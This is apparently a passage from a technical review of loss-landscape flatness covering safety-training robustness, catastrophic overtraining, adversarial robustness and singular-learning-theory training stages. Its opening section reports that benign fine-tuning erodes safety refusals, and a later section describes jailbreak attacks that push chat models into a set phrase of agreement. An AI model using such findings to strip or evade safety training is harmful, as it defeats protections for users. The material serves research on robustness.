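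Safety training can flatten a model's loss landscape without making the model robust. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information for refusals. Extra safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model then answered none of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, it answered 60% to 86% of the harmful requests, depending on how much safety training it had received. Sharpness in part of the last layer had risen 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

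The flatness that Guo and colleagues measured probably reflects, in part, the model's confidence in refusing, because their Fisher estimate uses the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which is small when the model is almost certain to refuse. The later rise in sharpness may therefore result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals, so the model could still recognize harmful requests.

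### Longer pretraining

Language models learn most of their abilities in pretraining, on large collections of text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it was 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks.

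Springer and colleagues trained smaller models of their own and added noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same trend. Longer pretraining still lowered perplexity before the noise was added, so perplexity after the noise first fell with more pretraining and then rose.

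Their analysis of a two-layer linear network explains the turning point. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a feature of size s lowers the loss by s², but it also gives the noise another signal to distort, which raises the loss by 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ is the noise in each weight. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this increase is 0.5s. Learning a feature of size 2 therefore lowers the noisy network's loss by 3 overall, while learning one of size 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Once only features smaller than 0.5 are left, further pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

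Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, a basin that widened throughout pretraining, and suggest that longer training might protect a model. Both findings could hold if a basin widens early in training and narrows later. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on roughly 160 tokens per weight, while Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-weight models on anywhere from about 130 tokens per weight to more than 4,000. The same pattern might also explain why Springer and colleagues saw no harm in OLMo models with seven billion weights, which were trained on only about 430 tokens per weight.

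*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem to learning-rate decay, the usual practice of shrinking the learning rate during pretraining. Decay lets the model settle into sharper regions, where fine-tuning does more damage. The final learning rate can't be the only factor, because Springer and colleagues reduced the rate to zero in all their small models, in both short and long runs. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow.

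Rofin and colleagues compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss and found that those with lower learning rates forgot less. Larger steps changed the model's internal features in proportion to their size, but improved the loss less than proportionally.

### Flatness as a remedy for forgetting

If sharpness causes forgetting, pretraining for flatness should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested this in models with 20 to 150 million weights, comparing SAM with the standard optimizer, AdamW. They compared the models at equal fine-tuning loss, so that learning less of the new task could not make a model seem to forget less. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on code raised its pretraining loss by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, and by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW. SAM's advantage remained when the models started from equal pretraining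 loss, so slower training alone did not explain it.

SAM also helped when Watts and colleagues applied it only late in training. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. Compared with standard training over the same stretch, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on maths and by 40% after 4-bit quantization. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting in the small models, even at settings that made the pretrained model worse. These results are good evidence that the choice of pretraining method affects forgetting, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, since all three changes affect more than curvature.

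Chen and colleagues instead added random noise to the weights at every pretraining step. They argue that benign fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, so a model that tolerates noise should forget little. Their own measurements contradict the first part. The table gives the loss of their small GPT-2 models on the original text, with noise of 0.02 in each weight or after fine-tuning on three kinds of data:

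| Pretraining | No change | Noise | Web text | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 | 5.99 | 7.00 |
| Weak SAM | 3.06 | 3.47 | 7.67 | 6.85 | 7.25 |
| Strong SAM | 3.08 | 3.32 | 4.47 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Weak continuous dropout | 3.06 | 3.25 | 8.89 | 9.04 | 9.71 |
| Random weight noise | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 | 3.56 | 3.71 |

In the units Chen and colleagues report, fine-tuning moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the noise did, yet it did far more damage. Tolerance to weight noise also does not reliably predict which models forget less when fine-tuned. Continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's internal activity by random noise, made the model more tolerant of weight noise than AdamW did, but much more forgetful. Weak SAM also led to more forgetting than AdamW at this distance, although it led to less after shorter moves. Strong SAM and random weight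 noise, the two methods that protected the model best, did improve noise tolerance, so there is some link between the two. These comparisons hold fixed the distance the weights moved, whereas Watts and colleagues held the fine-tuning loss fixed, which is closer to what a developer needs.

Seeking flatness during fine-tuning itself gives less protection than limiting the update. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had received extensive safety training, using either a version of SAM based on adaptive sharpness or LoRA. The figures are the share of harmful requests that each model answered afterwards:

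| Model and method | 100 benign examples | 5,000 benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive SAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive SAM | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the protection weakens with more data. With adaptive SAM, this held for Qwen, where the benefit shrank from 43 percentage points to 23, but not for Llama, where it stayed at about 18.

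Properties of a pretrained model other than flatness also matter for later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine one-billion-weight models that differed in pretraining weight decay and learning rate. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

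### Predicting the result of a fine-tuning run

Flatness might help a developer decide whether a fine-tuning run is worth doing. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that uses 24 features of a planned run. Fourteen describe the dataset, and ten come from a trial of 100 training steps, including a flatness proxy measured by perturbing the weights and recording how much the loss changes. They trained the predictor on more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B. On 370 held-out runs, its typical error was 1.47 percentage points of MMLU accuracy.

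Luo and colleagues used SHAP values to divide each prediction among the features, and flatness ranked near the top, alongside the stability of the loss. But SHAP describes how a predictor uses its inputs, and two related features can share credit for the same information. Showing that flatness adds predictive power would require removing it alone and measuring the error again, whereas the main experiments remove only whole groups of features. The ten trial features alone gave an error of 3.38 points, compared with 3.33 for a simpler baseline that relied on how fast the loss fell during the trial. Flatness and the other trial features by themselves therefore showed no gain over the loss curve, though they might still help in combination with the dataset features.

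One run predicted to fail had a flatness of 0.41, compared with about 0.6 in successful runs. After Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed other optimizer settings and cleaned the data, the MMLU score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. They made all the changes together, so it is unclear from the improvement whether the sharp landscape had been part of the problem.

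## Robustness to adversarial inputs

Adversarial examples are inputs with a small, deliberate alteration that makes a network give a wrong answer. Attacks on image classifiers usually limit how much they alter the image, commonly to a change of at most 8/255 of the range of each colour value, which people hardly notice. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the limit whenever it goes over. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

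Adversarial training generates such examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It minimises the adversarial loss, which replaces each training input with the worst altered version x′ that the limit allows:

(1/n) × [max ℓ(f(x′₁; w), y₁) + … + max ℓ(f(x′ₙ; w), yₙ)]

### Turning an input change into a weight change

In a flat loss landscape, small changes to the weights change the loss little, but an adversarial attack changes the input. In a linear layer, the two kinds of change are equivalent, as discussed under relative sharpness. If an attack changes the layer's features from φ to φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation or reflection and Δ is the relative size of the change, the layer's output is the same as if the weights had changed from w to w + ΔwA.

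Most layers of a network lie before a non-linear step, and there a change in the input and the weight change with the same effect differ in size. Suppose a network turns its input x into the feature max(0, 10x − 9) and multiplies that by a weight of 2. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the feature from 1 to 2, so a 10% change in the input has the same effect as doubling the weight. At x = 0.8 the feature is zero, so the output is zero whatever the weight is. Raising x from 0.8 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 2, which no change in the weight can reproduce.

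Even in a linear network, an attacker can alter each image differently, while a change in the weights affects all images at once. Flatness of the average loss is therefore weak evidence about any single image, and a guarantee against attacks has to use the loss on each image separately.

### From flatness to a safe radius

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived such a guarantee from the weights w that turn a network's last features φ into scores for the classes. They used a simple form of relative sharpness, the squared norm of these weights times the trace of their Hessian, which is an upper bound on Petzka and colleagues' R. For cross-entropy on one input it has an exact formula:

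κ = ‖w‖² × [ŷ₁(1 − ŷ₁) + … + ŷₖ(1 − ŷₖ)] × ‖φ‖²

Here ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ are the probabilities that the network gives to the k classes. The right answer does not appear in the formula.

The argument then runs from the input to the loss:

1. If the input changes by a distance δ, the features change by at most Lδ. L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the earlier layers can stretch any change.
2. If the features have length at least r, their relative change Δ is at most Lδ/r.
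3. The same loss would result from a weight change of relative size Δ, so the loss rises by at most

Δ × ‖w‖ × ‖gradient‖ + ½Δ²κ + Δ³kmL³/24

where m is the number of features. The last term limits how fast the curvature itself can change. Walter and colleagues dropped the first term on the assumption that the network is at a minimum. Setting the remainder equal to the largest acceptable rise in loss gives a safe radius in feature space, and multiplying by r/L gives one in input space. Lower sharpness makes the radius larger.

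The radius stops growing as κ approaches zero, because the third term remains. Walter and colleagues say that they did not intend the bound to be tight in practice, and it can be loose. For example, with ten classes, 512 features, L = 10, r = 1 and an acceptable rise of 0.1, the safe radius is only 0.0008 even with no curvature. The theorem requires inputs of length at most 1, and on that scale the usual 8/255 attack on a small colour image has a length of about 0.03, roughly 40 times the safe radius. Doubling L would cut the radius to a quarter, and L is large in most real networks.

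The assumption of a minimum causes a more serious problem. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that training minimises the average loss, so the slopes for individual examples cancel out without each being zero. His counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Lowering the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the maximum rise of 0.000011 guaranteed by the formula without the slope.

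The missing slope term is also large in trained networks. Opazo changed the last features of five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the effect on 2,048 test images. For a change of 0.1% of the features' length, the slope term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. He also used curvature alone to compute a radius within which the loss should rise by at most 0.1. For 24% of the network-image pairs, the loss rose by more than 0.1 within that radius.

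Opazo proves a replacement that keeps the slope. If the features change by a distance d, the loss rises by at most

d × ‖g‖ + D²d²/8

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The bound needs no minimum and no lower limit on the features' length, though turning it into a guarantee for inputs still requires a value for L. When the acceptable rise is small, the safe radius is close to that rise divided by ‖g‖. The slope then largely determines the radius, and relative sharpness does not enter the bound at all.

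Relative sharpness in this form also depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no probability but can raise ‖w‖² without limit. Opazo removes the ambiguity by subtracting the average of the class vectors from each one. The correction was small for the classifiers he trained, at most about 12%.

### Why an attack can end in a flat region

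The middle factor of κ measures how unsure the network is. With two classes it equals 2ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is 0.48 at 60% confidence and 0.0198 at 99% confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct. The table shows an attack that gradually lowers the probability of the right answer. The slope is how much the loss rises for each unit the wrong class's score gains on the right class's score.

| Probability of the right answer | Loss | Slope | Confidence term |
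|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |

As an attack alters an input, the curvature of the loss peaks where the network's prediction is least certain, then falls once the network predicts the wrong class with high confidence. Walter and colleagues call the flat region where this happens the uncanny valley. Low curvature at an input therefore does not show that the network has classified it correctly.

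The word "valley" is misleading because the table shows that the loss for the right answer is steepest there, although Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish. The curvature is low because the loss is almost linear. Small changes in the weights can still alter the loss considerably, so the region is flat when measured by the Hessian's trace but not when measured by the worst-case rise in loss. The loss levels off late in their attacks, perhaps because the image has reached the limit on how far it can be changed. Each step moves a colour value by 2/255, so four steps in one direction reach the limit of 8/255.

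### What the attacks found

Walter and colleagues trained four image classifiers (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and recorded relative sharpness at each step of a PGD attack. Their 2024 paper also covers networks with adversarial training and three language models of about seven billion weights:

| Networks | Relative sharpness during the attack |
|---|---|
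| All four classifiers, CIFAR-10 | Rose until about the third step, then fell almost to zero |
| All four classifiers, CIFAR-100 | Started fairly high, then fell to a very low level |
| WideResNet, trained against changes of up to 5/255 | Rose and fell, but later in the attack |
| WideResNet, trained against changes of 6/255 to 8/255 | Stayed high until a stronger attack brought it down |
| Vicuna | Rose, then slowly fell |
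| Guanaco | Same pattern, but weaker |
| Llama-2 | Stayed comparatively high |

The agreement among the image classifiers is good evidence for the pattern, though the formula for κ makes the pattern likely in any network that an attack can push into a confident mistake. In WideResNet, the four layers before the last one also showed the pattern, which the formula for the last layer does not guarantee.

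The evidence from language models is weaker. Walter and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests with an attack that searches for prompts that make a model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. They conclude that language models have uncanny valleys too, because individual attacks on each of the three models showed sharpness rising and then falling. On average, only Vicuna showed this clearly. They suggest that the attack was limited because prompts consist of separate tokens, which cannot be adjusted smoothly, and that stronger attacks would reveal flat regions in the other two models. The loss is also different here because it is computed on the reply that the attacker wants. A successful attack therefore lowers the loss, and a flat region means that the model has become confident of giving that reply. The argument that all curvature comes from the last layer also does not cover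 transformers, because attention can add curvature.

Another experiment changed sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive number s, which changes the network's confidence but not its answers. If the right class leads by 2 points in a two-class problem, its probability is 88%. With s = 10, the lead becomes 20 points and the confidence term falls from 0.21 to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. ‖w‖² grows only a hundredfold, so sharpness falls.

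In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger values of the scaling factor s kept the loss almost constant along the path of a weak attack until it suddenly rose. Images with lower sharpness at the start of the path had wider regions of stable loss, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Walter and colleagues interpret these results as confirming that flatness gives local robustness. The results do show that sharpness predicts how the loss behaves nearby, but scaling does not move the boundaries between classes, so it cannot make a network's answers more robust.

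Under a stronger attack with the usual 8/255 limit, the original network's robust accuracy was 0%. With s = 100 it was 93%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images. But every adversarial example found against the original network also fooled the scaled ones. The scaled network was so confident that the attack had almost no gradient to follow, a failure known as gradient masking. Anyone who tested only with that attack would have mistaken a flat loss for robustness.

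Adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes. Walter and colleagues found that it made the regions of stable loss around images about 20 times wider in ResNet-18. The Hessian's trace did not reflect this improvement, since it was 0.6 for the ordinary network and 1.0 for the more robust one, which was less confident in its predictions.

Sharpness may be more useful for detecting an attack than for predicting whether it will succeed. Walter and colleagues used a single threshold on the sharpness measure κ to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones, with 92% accuracy in WideResNet. They present this result as preliminary. They did not test whether an attacker who knew about the threshold could evade it by stopping the attack at an ordinary level of confidence.

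### The adversarial loss is a different surface

Earlier studies had linked adversarial robustness to flatness more favourably, but they measured the flatness of the adversarial loss. A classifier with two weights shows how different this surface can be from the ordinary one. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive score means class A. The only example is (1, 0), which belongs to class A, and an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. The worst attack lowers the score by 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|). With w₁ fixed at 5, the losses are:

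| w₂ | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.079 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0.007 | 1.70 |

The ordinary loss is flat in w₂ because w₂ multiplies an input of zero. The adversarial loss rises as w₂ grows, and at w₂ = 60 the attack changes the classifier's answer. Training on the ordinary loss would not penalize a large w₂.

The adversarial loss also has a kink at w₂ = 0, where the attacker switches from raising x₂ to lowering it, so the Hessian doesn't exist there. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) proved that, for linear classifiers, limiting the change in each input separately produces such kinks wherever a weight changes sign. Limiting the total length of the change produces a kink only where all the weights are zero. Their analysis of general models also implies that flattening the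 loss as a function of the input tends to make the adversarial loss less smooth as a function of the weights. Intuitively, when the loss is nearly level around the worst input, a small change in the weights can move that input a long way.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit badly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until its robust accuracy was 84% on training images but only 43% on test images. Robust accuracy on test images peaked about halfway through training. The adversarial loss was flat along random directions in the weights until then, and became steadily sharper afterwards as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

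Two earlier groups looked for a link between loss-landscape geometry and adversarial robustness but did not find one. They generated adversarial images once, against the original network, and reused them as they changed its weights. Wu and colleagues generated new adversarial images at every weight setting, as the definition of adversarial loss requires.

They then trained for flatness directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, is close to SAM applied to the adversarial loss, with the size of the uphill step set in proportion to each layer's weights. It added about 8% to training time. The table gives robust accuracy on test images, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

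| Dataset | Adversarial training, best | End | With weight perturbation, best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |

Much of the benefit at the end of training comes from preventing the late decline, but the best checkpoints improved too. Greater flatness did not always help. Among the methods Wu and colleagues first compared, stopping ordinary adversarial training early gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not yet learned enough. A very large weight perturbation flattened the surface further but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

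*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) used measurements of the loss surface instead of pictures. The researchers moved each layer's weights in random directions by up to half the norm of that layer's weights, attacked the images again, and recorded how much the adversarial loss rose. Across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. When they measured the rise in the ordinary loss instead, the correlation was only 0.27.

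The contrast between 0.85 and 0.27 shows why these findings need not conflict with those of Walter and colleagues. A network can have a flat ordinary loss and a steep adversarial loss, as in the two-weight example, and only flatness of the adversarial loss has shown a strong link to robustness. That link is less surprising, since the adversarial loss already includes the attacks. Measuring this flatness requires running an attack at every weight setting, so it cannot replace testing a network against attacks.

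The correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how well flatness predicts mistakes. A network that gave ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3, but networks trained with ordinary adversarial training reached an adversarial loss of about 4 on test images. Stutz and colleagues note that changes in loss above 2.3 mostly reflect how confident the wrong answers are rather than their number. Larger class scores could raise both the loss on wrong answers and its sensitivity to the weights, which would produce part of the correlation. The correlation was 0.54 when flatness was measured by the worst-case rise in loss over much smaller weight changes.

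Some individual methods also break the pattern. The errors below are the share of images that a network gets wrong under attack:

| Method | Training error | Test error | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| A smooth activation function (SiLU) | 5.6% | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks flat regions | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
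| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The SiLU network was sharper on average than the baseline but slightly more robust, and the flattest of the five networks ranked only third in robustness. The three flattest networks also fitted their training images much less closely than the other two. Flatness might be partly a by-product of not overfitting, and these comparisons cannot separate the two. A direct test would compare networks that have equal training error but differ in flatness.

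Later work has continued to link flatness to adversarial robustness. Zhang, He and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can improve adversarial robustness even without adversarial examples in training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) presents a flatter plot of the adversarial loss as a sign of higher robust accuracy. The plot is weak evidence because it shows a random slice of the loss landscape, and the researchers did not adjust it for the scale of the network's weights.

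## Dividing training into stages by degeneracy

Singular learning theory (SLT) predicts that as a Bayesian learner gets more data, it stays near one kind of solution, then switches, over a narrow range of sample sizes, to another that fits better but has a higher local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers have borrowed this prediction to study ordinary training, looking for stages in the curve of the estimated LLC.

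### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples and L is the average negative log-probability of the right answers. Take the region around one minimum with loss L. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum get very little probability, so the region's share depends on the volume of weights within about 1/n of it. By the definition of the LLC, that volume is about c × n^(−λ) if the multiplicity is 1. The region's share is therefore proportional to

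exp(−nL) × c × n^(−λ)

Minus the logarithm of this quantity is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − log c

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Watanabe proved a rigorous version of the free energy formula, which includes an additional log log n term when the multiplicity is above 1. Because nL grows much faster than λ log n, the most important factor shifts from a low λ to a low loss as the amount of data increases.

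Suppose solution B has a loss 0.05 lower than solution A, and a λ that is higher by 15. B takes over when 0.05n = 15 log n, which happens near n = 2,325:

| Examples | B's gain from lower loss | B's cost from higher λ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 103.6 | About 10²³ to 1 for A |
| 2,250 | 112.5 | 115.8 | 27 to 1 for A |
| 2,400 | 120.0 | 116.7 | 26 to 1 for B |
| 3,000 | 150.0 | 120.1 | About 10¹³ to 1 for B |

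Adding 7% more data, from 2,250 examples to 2,400, reverses the odds, although neither solution has changed.

The table leaves out the constant c, which contains the curvature and the prior. If B's constant were 22,000 times smaller than A's, the transition from A to B would happen near n = 2,550 instead. Curvature can therefore change the n at which a transition happens, even though it doesn't affect λ.

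### The gap between this process and gradient descent

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the volumes of distant regions don't affect it. A solution with lower free energy may be out of reach because the loss rises on every path to it. Training progress is also measured in steps, whereas a posterior changes with the number of examples.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two processes in a network with 18 parameters. The network is trained to compress six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each input has an arrow in the plane, and at many of the solutions the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which represents five inputs and drops the sixth, has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. The hexagon, which represents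 all six, has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three more parameters (two for the new arrow and one for its bias), which adds 3/2 to λ.

The free-energy formula predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and in samples from the posterior it did so between 600 and 700. The match probably depends partly on the constant terms, because the listed losses and coefficients alone give a crossing near 445, or near 1,010 if the loss is halved to agree with the probability model.

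Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lingered at the same family of solutions, and each sudden drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But in these experiments SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It says that when training moves abruptly between two solutions, a Bayesian learner would also switch between them at some sample size. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed.

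A falling loss and a rising LLC are also weak evidence for the Bayesian account in particular, because the dynamics of gradient descent can explain this pattern without a posterior. In deep linear networks, gradient descent moves from one saddle to the next and learns the largest components of the data first, so complexity rises as the loss falls.

### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the idea to two transformers. One is a language model with about three million weights and two layers of attention heads, with nothing between them. The other has about 50,000 weights and solves regression problems. Each of its inputs is a series of worked examples, all generated by the same hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network must predict the next answer.

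To find the stages, they estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and fitted a smooth curve through the estimates. They then looked for points where the curve was level, and treated these as boundaries. The idea is that a level stretch marks a brief stay near one solution. Only afterwards did they look for what had changed inside the network between one boundary and the next. The loss fell in every stage:

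| Stage | Steps | Estimated LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Rose | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Rose | Began to use position; learned common runs of three and four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Fell | Heads that attend to the previous token strengthened |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rose | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
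| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Rose | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rose | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Fell | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Fell | Became worse still on them; many normalization weights went to zero |

The language model's progress can be seen in how it completes single words. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so it builds most words from several tokens. In the first stage it became better at predicting "ll" after "te". In the second it learned to complete "Linux", which takes three tokens. In the third and fourth it became better at completing the surname "Dursley" when the name had already appeared in the passage, which induction heads do.

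Several measurements support these descriptions. Near the end of the first stage, the language model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Setting the position information to zero barely affected the loss until the end of that stage, but raised it afterwards. The regression model's predictions shrank towards zero during its first stage. Zero is the best guess for a network that ignores the examples, because the hidden rules average to zero.

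The stage boundaries match some changes only loosely. The heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to connect with each other in the second stage, before the model's attention patterns or outputs showed any sign of the circuit. The previous-token heads kept strengthening through the third and fourth stages. Each network also had a fifth and final stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. Either their measurements missed a new structure, or the LLC can change without one forming.

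Training with five random seeds gave similar results. The first four language stages appeared in every run, although in three runs the last stage split into further ones. All five regression stages appeared in all five runs.

Curvature was a much worse guide to the stage boundaries. In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one of the four. They also began rising at around step 120,000, while the estimated LLC was still falling. The loss showed two of the regression model's boundaries clearly, but the language model's less clearly. The LLC curve therefore contains information that these quicker measurements lack, at least in networks of this size.

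The title of one version of the paper claims that degeneracy "drives" development. The experiments can't establish that, since new structure could just as well cause the change in degeneracy. The researchers leave the question of cause to future work.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

The LLC falls in three of the stages in the table, which the Bayesian account doesn't predict. If solution B has both a lower loss and a lower λ than solution A, the first two terms of the free energy favour B at every sample size. A Bayesian learner would therefore have preferred B from the start, unless the constant terms favoured A enough to outweigh them. Gradient descent might still pass through A first, because A is easier to reach.

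Hoogland and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism for the regression model. A normalization weight multiplies one channel of the network's internal activity. When that weight goes to zero, the channel stops affecting the output, so the weights that feed it can change without affecting the output either. Suppose a channel computes g × (a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀x₁₀). While g is not zero and the network needs the channel, the data determine ten independent quantities, the products of g with each a, so the channel contributes 5 to λ. If other channels take over its function and g becomes zero while the a's do not, only a change in g can raise the loss, and the contribution drops to 1/2.

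In the third and fourth regression stages, a large share of the weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the network came to compute its output from a handful of channels. These changes may explain part of the fall in the estimate, but the researchers did not test this by intervening on those weights. A change in the scale of the weights, which affects the estimate, could also explain part of the fall.

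The fall in the third language stage is harder to explain. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be involved, but they leave the question open.

### Following single attention heads

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduced two refinements for this purpose, which can be combined. The weight-refined LLC holds every weight fixed except those of one component, such as an attention head, and measures how fast the volume of good settings for that component shrinks. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training mixture.

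Refined LLCs for the parts of a model do not add up to the LLC for the whole. For the loss (u + v − 1)², the full LLC is 1/2, because a change in one weight can offset a change in the other. Each weight also has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is held fixed, so the refined values sum to 1.

The researchers tracked all 16 heads of a two-layer language model with the same design as Hoogland's. Early in training the heads' curves looked alike, and later they drew apart. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions:

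- heads that attend to the previous token
- heads that attend to the current token
- induction heads
- "multigram" heads, which predict common sequences of tokens that may have gaps in them

In the second layer, heads with a high refined LLC had memorised more sequences, while heads with a low one performed tasks that can be described briefly, such as induction or closing brackets.

The match is striking, but it is based on only 16 heads, and the multigram group contains every head that didn't fit elsewhere. Some of the separation could also come from differences in weight scale between heads. The researchers trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

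By the end of training, the two induction heads had almost identical refined LLCs on the ordinary data mixture, but one had a clearly higher refined LLC on code. This difference led to a prediction, which the researchers confirmed independently by disabling each head in turn. The passages where disabling the higher-LLC head hurt performance most contained more punctuation and special characters.

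The same approach led them to a circuit that nobody had described before. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simple sequences that such a model can predict. From the third stage on, the first-layer multigram heads' LLCs on this text fell relative to their LLCs on ordinary text. The heads seemed to be switching from simple sequences to some other task.

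The researchers checked this on brackets. One second-layer head specialises in closing them, and disabling it sharply raised the loss on closing brackets. They then replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with average values, but only where the bracket head reads them. By the end of training, this did little harm on simple brackets but raised the loss when one pair was nested inside another, as with a quotation in parentheses. This effect first appeared at about the time the LLC curves had suggested. A separate measure of how strongly second-layer heads read from first-layer heads also rose for the multigram heads during the fourth stage. The interventions are the main evidence for the circuit, while the refined LLC indicated where and when to look for it.

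### Solutions that appear and then vanish

If training trades loss against complexity, a simple solution should sometimes appear and later give way to a complicated one. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case where both solutions are known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression problems like those above, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M.

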